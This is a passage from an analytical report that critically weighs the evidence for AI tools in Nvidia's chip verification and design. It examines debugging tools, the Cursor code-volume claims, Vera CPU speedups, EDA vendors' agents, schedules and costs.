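The size of the time saving is much less certain. Later faults may be easier because engineers have already fixed the worst ones, and a team that has spent months studying credit problems will recognise the next one sooner with any tool. The published cases may also be the most successful ones. Even the usual time by hand is unclear, since the table gives two to four weeks, but all three cases would have taken two weeks or less.

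A fairer test would use old faults with known causes. Nvidia could give the same traces and analysis programs to two groups of engineers, let only one group use the language model, and measure how long each took to find the right cause. This would also separate the model's contribution from that of the traces.

The evidence on adoption has similar gaps. Selvan and Rajan report that full-chip teams and related groups took up the system quickly, but don't say how many engineers use it or how often. They also say adoption requires no code changes or recompilation. That can only be true for teams whose simulations already include the trackers, because the trackers are code that somebody has to add and compile.

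### Other reports by Nvidia's verification engineers

Nvidia's formal verification engineers published a smaller test with a clearer comparison. In *Towards Automated Verification IP Instantiation via LLMs*, Bany Hamad, Marcotte and Suhaib tried to save engineers the work of adding ready-made checkers to a design, such as those for queues and arbiters. The DVCon U.S. (2025) programme lists their talk for 25 February.

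The team chose this task after testing how well models write assertions from scratch. With three examples in the prompt, ChipNeMo-70B always produced valid syntax but scored 0.333 out of 1 on a check of the signals it used. GPT-4 scored 0.323. A ready-made checker already contains the assertions, so the model only has to recognise where the checker belongs and connect the right signals.

Their system cuts the RTL into pieces the model can read, and it retrieves instructions and examples for each checker. After the model writes the connections, ordinary software looks up missing details in other files and lists the results a person should review. With retrieval, the system got all 7 queue checkers and 11 of the 12 arbiter checkers right. The same task produced no correct checkers without retrieval. Fixed examples in the prompt helped less, with 1 arbiter checker right, 4 wrong and 7 missing.

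A difference of 18 to 0 is very unlikely to be luck, even with only 19 checkers. This comparison also isolates the effect of one component much better than the PerfInsights comparison does. The general model Llama 3 70B, with retrieval, did much better than a smaller model trained specially on chips, which supports the case for giving a general model the right documents. But Bany Hamad and colleagues give no figure for the time saved, and an engineer who knows the design might place 19 checkers quickly.

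Poovaiah (2025), another Nvidia engineer, reported a far smaller gain in debugging time than Selvan and Rajan did. Poovaiah presented the work, *Applying Generative AI in Post-Silicon Validation*, at the Verification Futures conference in Austin, where Grandhi also spoke. The experiment tested AI on manufactured chips, but it used a small four-core RISC-V computer, not an Nvidia chip, and the slides describe it as a laboratory proof of concept.

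The aim was to expose rare faults that occur when several cores change the same memory at almost the same time. A language model with 7 to 13 billion parameters proposed test plans using retrieved parts of the processor's specification. Software then rejected illegal plans and turned the rest into instructions. These checks raised the share of tests that ran from 72% to 95%.

Handwritten tests triggered the rare events 1.2 times per 1,000 runs, random tests 3.4 times and the model's tests 6.1 times. Combining random tests with the model's raised the rate to 7.0. If the roughly 50,000 runs were divided evenly among the four methods, the model's tests triggered about 76 events and the random ones about 43, so the difference probably isn't due to chance. However, the model had an advantage over a general random generator because its prompt included the kind of event to aim for.

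Poovaiah also used a language model to summarise the logs and grouped similar failures with statistical methods. Together these cut the typical time to a first explanation from 6.5 hours to 2.4, a factor of 2.7. The final slide overstates this as going from hours to minutes. A first explanation isn't a confirmed cause, so this figure and the PerfInsights ones don't measure the same thing. Still, the factor of 2.7 may be a better guide to what AI adds when engineers already have usable logs and don't have to wait weeks for waveforms.

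Nvidia engineers have also reported on commercial tools. Synopsys' *Reducing Manual Effort and Achieving Better Chip Verification Coverage* describes how one Nvidia team ranked its tests by usefulness and let software exclude situations the design can never reach. For the invented queue, excluding these situations would stop engineers from trying to write a test in which a correct design holds seventeen items. The team advised doing this early in a project, when there is more time to fix the bugs it uncovers.

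Stuart Oberman, a vice president of GPU hardware engineering at Nvidia, gave a keynote at the conference on the same day that Selvan and Rajan presented PerfInsights. The keynote's abstract describes AI agents for RTL design and verification as "emerging" but also becoming essential for designing more complex chips on faster schedules.

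## Company-wide figures on coding, tools and chip schedules

Most of the evidence on Nvidia's AI tools comes from small tests or single teams, but a few figures cover the whole company. The best known are for Cursor, the AI code editor that engineers can also use with PerfInsights. More than 30,000 Nvidia developers reportedly use Cursor and produce three times as much code as before, with no rise in the bug rate.

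### Where the Cursor figures come from

The source is a customer story on Cursor's own website. It quotes Wei Luo, a vice president of engineering at Nvidia, and Fabian Theuring, a senior software architect, and ends by inviting readers to try the product. The page has no date, but it appears just below a story from 13 February 2026 in Cursor's list of customer stories.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already made a similar claim in an October 2025 talk to investors, transcribed by Citadel Securities (2025). He said that 100% of the company's software engineers and chip designers worked with AI, mostly Cursor. Nvidia declined to comment further, according to Dataconomy (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the next month Huang told staff he had heard that some managers wanted their people to use less AI, and asked, "Are you insane?" Adoption was therefore probably less uniform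 than he had told investors, and some employees may use Cursor every day because he expects them to.

The tripling is harder to interpret because Cursor doesn't say whether it counted lines of code or commits, the changes that programmers save to a project's shared code. Theuring's team has automated its commits, so an engineer who used to save one large change might now save three small ones. If Cursor counted lines, wordier code would raise the figure too. TechRadar's *Cursor claims more than 30,000 Nvidia engineers commit 3x more code* points out that, in general, the volume of code is weak evidence of its quality or long-term value.

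The press also changed the starting point. Luo says in Cursor's story that Nvidia already had other AI coding tools, some of them its own, so the increase is relative to the time before Cursor. The Tom's Hardware headline, *Nvidia now produces three times as much code as before AI*, makes it relative to the time before AI. Language models also improved quickly over this period, so Nvidia might have seen part of the increase with any editor that used the newer models.

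### How much of the code is for chips

Every example in Cursor's story is about software, and none involves RTL, a testbench or a chip. Experienced engineers who work on servers now take on user interfaces, new staff learn unfamiliar code faster, and Luo's team has automated some bug fixes. For those fixes, the software collects the bug report and related documents, then Cursor changes the code and runs tests.

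Some chip engineers use Cursor, since the PerfInsights team does. But according to Nvidia's February 2026 annual report, "more than half" of its engineers work on software. The rest include people who design circuit boards and other equipment, so chip designers are probably a minority of the 30,000.

An average across such a mixed group doesn't show what happened in chip design. Suppose 18,000 of the users write software, 12,000 work on hardware, and all of them used to commit the same amount of code. If the software engineers now commit 4.3 times as much and the hardware engineers' output stays the same, the average still roughly triples.

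More code is also a doubtful goal for a chip. The architecture fixes what the circuits must do, so a designer who describes the hypothetical queue in 300 lines of RTL instead of 100 has probably made it harder to check. Extra test code can be useful if it tests new situations.

### What a flat bug rate means

Cursor says that bug rates "have stayed flat" but doesn't say what it divided the bugs by. Readers of the Tom's Hardware article disagreed about what this meant. One argued that three times the code at the same bug rate means three times the bugs. Another thought the number of bugs must have stayed the same, because otherwise Nvidia would have nothing to boast about.

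Either could be right. A hypothetical team used to commit 100,000 lines a month in 500 changes, which introduced 100 new bugs. It now commits 300,000 lines.

| The flat rate is bugs per... | New bugs a month | Bugs per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lines | 300 | 1.0 |
| change, with three times as many changes | 300 | 1.0 |
| change, with each change three times as long | 100 | 0.33 |
| month | 100 | 0.33 |

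Even 300 bugs a month might be acceptable if the team really does three times as much useful work, though it would have to find and fix 200 more bugs each month. If the number stayed at 100, the code has a third as many bugs per line, a remarkable result that Cursor would probably have advertised more prominently.

The figure also depends on how many of the bugs are found. Cursor acknowledges in its story that faster coding moved the bottleneck to code review, testing and debugging. If those stages can uncover only 100 bugs a month, the team will record 100 whether it created 100 or 300. If it created 300, the other 200 will appear later, perhaps after the release.

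For a chip, the total number of bugs matters more than the bug rate. If testing catches 98% of bugs, two of the 100 get through, or six of the 300. A driver team can fix six bugs with an update, but after tape-out a single serious bug in the RTL can force a respin.

### Faster processors for verification

In July 2026 Nvidia also said it was moving its chip-design software to Vera, its new central processor (CPU). At the same time, it expanded the set of AI agents and models it offers to other companies. Only the second change was about AI, but SiliconANGLE's headline, *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026), combined the two.

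Simulation and formal verification still run mostly on CPUs. NVIDIA reported in a blog post that its Vera CPU ran selected jobs up to 1.5 times as fast in early tests with Cadence's formal tool Jasper and Synopsys's simulator VCS. Jasper uses some machine learning to organise its proofs, but the speedup doesn't come from AI because the tests compared processors.

The post gives no baseline, and Nvidia's slide, shown in *NVIDIA's Vera CPU Slashes Chip Verification Times at Cadence and Synopsys* (Mujtaba, 2026), labels it only "NVIDIA Production Solution". *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026) reports that Tim Costa, an Nvidia vice president, compared Vera with AMD's "Epyc Torrent" systems in a call with journalists. "Torrent" is probably a mishearing of Turin, AMD's name for a recent generation of server processors. That generation includes many models, and Costa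 didn't say which one Nvidia had used.

Vera's lead depends heavily on which rival chip it is compared with. In more general tests by the website Phoronix, which NVIDIA quotes, Vera was 1.5 times as fast as a 128-core rival but only 10% faster than AMD's EPYC 9575F, which is built for high clock speeds. A three-week simulation would take two weeks with the larger speedup and about 19 days with the smaller one.

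Nvidia's VCS test used the same number of cores on both processors, so it compares the speed of individual cores. Vera has 88 cores. If each is 1.5 times as fast as a rival's, together they match 132 of the rival's cores, slightly more than a 128-core processor has. An engineer waiting for one long simulation would notice the extra speed per core, but a team running thousands of short tests might not.

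Cozma and Lam (2026), in *NVIDIA's Vera Whitepaper Has a Thread Loose*, criticise Nvidia for other Vera comparisons, including a 1.8-fold gain shown in an unlabelled picture. But they also call the processor core "genuinely formidable", so a real gain on verification work is quite plausible, even if the 1.5-fold figure turns out to be a favourable case.

Faster processors can shorten the simulation, which AI debugging tools can't do. But faster processors don't improve a badly chosen test. For example, the random test of the hypothetical queue would still take decades to fill all sixteen slots.

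### Agents that Nvidia sells and agents that it uses

In its other July announcement, Nvidia added physics simulation and mathematical solvers that agents can call as tools to its Agent Toolkit, a collection of software for building AI agents (NVIDIA, 2026). It also promoted its Nemotron 3 Ultra model for writing RTL. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the main sellers of EDA tools, build their own agents with parts of this software.

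Silicon Semiconductor's *Synopsys showcases NVIDIA collaboration* describes one such product, Synopsys's verification agent, in which a main agent is meant to break a verification goal into tasks and assign them to specialised agents, whose jobs range from planning tests to tracing failures. For the invented queue, one agent might detect that no test has filled all sixteen slots, and another could write a test that stops the memory controller.

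Siemens (2026) puts more emphasis on checking. Its agents compare their work with the results of conventional design software at every step, which limits how far an agent can go wrong.

The sellers claim very large gains. The table sets those gains against what is public about use by Nvidia's own engineers.

| Product | Claimed gain | Use at Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence ChipStack, for RTL and verification | Over 40 times faster validation | Engineers "will use" it |
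| Cadence AuraStack, for chip packages and circuit boards | Up to 20 times faster physics simulation | Already in use, according to Burke |
| Synopsys verification agent | Up to 50 times faster route to checked RTL | No specific statement |
| Siemens Solido, for measuring standard cells | Over 10 times faster | No specific statement |

The ChipStack entry comes from a June 2026 press release, which Design & Reuse reprinted as *Cadence Unveils Industry’s First Fully Autonomous Virtual Engineer for Chip Design*. It says that thousands of Nvidia engineers run millions of tests a year, that each of them will use ChipStack agents, and that the agents will cut a typical five-week verification loop to less than a day. The time saving can't apply to a simulation of a full GPU, which takes three to four weeks by itself. The claim must be about smaller blocks or shorter tests, where engineers spend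 most of the five weeks writing tests and studying failures.

Burke (2026), in *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*, says that Nvidia's engineers already apply AuraStack to the company's own AI systems and that Nvidia is designing its next chips with these agents. Nvidia's July announcement claims less and gives no figures for its own designers. Burke also notes that the gains are the sellers' own figures, and wants named customers and audited baselines for Synopsys's 50-fold claim. An early result from Synopsys's work with Microsoft is much smaller, at 25 to 40% less time per round of debugging.

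Huang was cautious a few months earlier, in an April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He predicted that agents would make far greater use of existing chip-design software, but said this hadn't happened because they "aren't good enough at using their tools yet", as quoted by thetranscriptdesk, in *Jensen Huang*. Agents have improved since then, but his remark makes it unlikely that they contributed much to any chip Nvidia had finished by that spring.

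### Schedules, redesigns and escaped faults

If AI has changed chip design as a whole, chips should reach tape-out sooner, need fewer respins or take fewer people to check. Nvidia doesn't publish how long it takes to get from the functional model to tape-out, how often a first version fails, or how many verification engineers worked on each generation.

Nvidia now aims to release a new generation of data-centre products every year. In a talk to investors, Huang attributed this pace to designing all the parts of a data centre together and keeping each generation compatible with existing software. He praised the AI coding tool Cursor in the same talk, but didn't give AI as a reason for the schedule.

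A company can release a chip every year even if each one takes three years to design, as long as it starts a new project every year. It can reach that pace by hiring more teams, and Nvidia has the money to do so. Its research and development spending was $6.3 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2026, 58% more than a year earlier, according to NVIDIA's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026).

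The best-known recent fault was in Blackwell, the GPU generation that Nvidia launched in 2024. Capacity Media's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang* reports that TSMC found it late. Nvidia had to rework the design before mass production, and corrected the fault by changing a mask. Quartz's *Nvidia's CEO says a design flaw in its new AI chip* mentions a possible delay of about three months.

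Huang said the chip was "functional" but the flaw made its yield low, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang admits AI chip design flaw was '100% Nvidia's fault'*. Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work. If only 20 of the 60 chips on a wafer work instead of 40, each working chip costs about twice as much.

The Blackwell flaw is a poor test of AI in verification because Nvidia said the chip needed no functional changes. Even a perfect version of FVDebug would probably have found nothing wrong. Nvidia was already using some AI design tools by then, so those tools didn't prevent every expensive mistake, but there is no public evidence that AI caused the flaw or helped correct it. Identifying a trend would also require fault counts from several generations of similarly complex chips.

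There is even less evidence on staffing. Cadence's figure of "1000s" of Nvidia engineers is a rough number for a single year, with no earlier figure for comparison. Huang told Patel that the number of engineers still limits chip design, so AI had not removed the shortage by April 2026.

Even if Nvidia published its schedules, it would be hard to tell how much AI had shortened them. Suppose the time from functional model to tape-out fell from 60 weeks to 50, and that 30 of the original weeks were spent waiting for simulations. Processors 1.5 times as fast would cut that wait to 20 weeks and explain the whole improvement, yet someone comparing only the totals could credit AI with all ten weeks. For now, no public change in Nvidia's schedules, redesigns, escaped faults or staffing can be credited to AI.

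### The cost of building the tools

Reported savings usually leave out what the tools cost. SlashGear made this point about NVCell, and a reader of Tom's Hardware argued that Nvidia could have hired three times as many programmers with the money it put into AI. Nvidia's income statement reports research and development as a single line, so outsiders can't tell how much the company spent on internal AI tools.

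Computing costs are easier to estimate than other costs, and some were low. At an assumed $3 per GPU hour, the 20,500 hours of training for ChipNeMo-70B cost about $62,000, and the 32,000 hours for PrefixRL's 64-bit adders cost about $96,000. These figures exclude failed experiments and, above all, salaries.

The salaries of the people who build a tool can outweigh its savings. NVCell saves about 6.7 person-years each time Nvidia moves its cell library to a new process. If ten people spent three years building it, Nvidia would not recover those 30 person-years until the fifth move.

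Nvidia has not answered the objection with figures, but it could reasonably reply that releasing a chip sooner is worth a lot of money. Its revenue was $81.6 billion in the April quarter, or about $6.3 billion a week. A tool that brought a major product forward by one week could pay for itself many times over, even if most of the early sales only replaced sales of an older chip. But the tool would have to shorten the whole project, and Nvidia hasn't shown that any of its tools did.

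The reply to the reader's suggestion has a similar weakness. Tripling a workforce of 30,000 would mean hiring 60,000 people, who would cost $12 billion a year at an assumed $200,000 each. Cursor surely costs far less, but the comparison makes sense only if three times the code is worth three times as much.

Companies also have to pay to run these tools, usually by the token for language models, and an agent that works for hours can use a great many tokens. Sellers evidently think their customers worry about this cost. In its July announcement, Nvidia says that Siemens's agents cut token costs by more than a factor of ten, while Burke gives a factor of five to ten. Neither gives the cost in dollars.

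Paying engineers to check the output is another running cost. If a reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, the imaginary team now needs 1,000 hours a month to review its 300,000 lines, up from 333 hours when it produced 100,000. AI can do some of the reviewing, but a person still has to read any code in which a mistake would be expensive.

A modest gain across a whole project could still be worthwhile. At Dally's goal of 5%, a tool that took 100 person-years to build would save 140 person-years on the first GPU.
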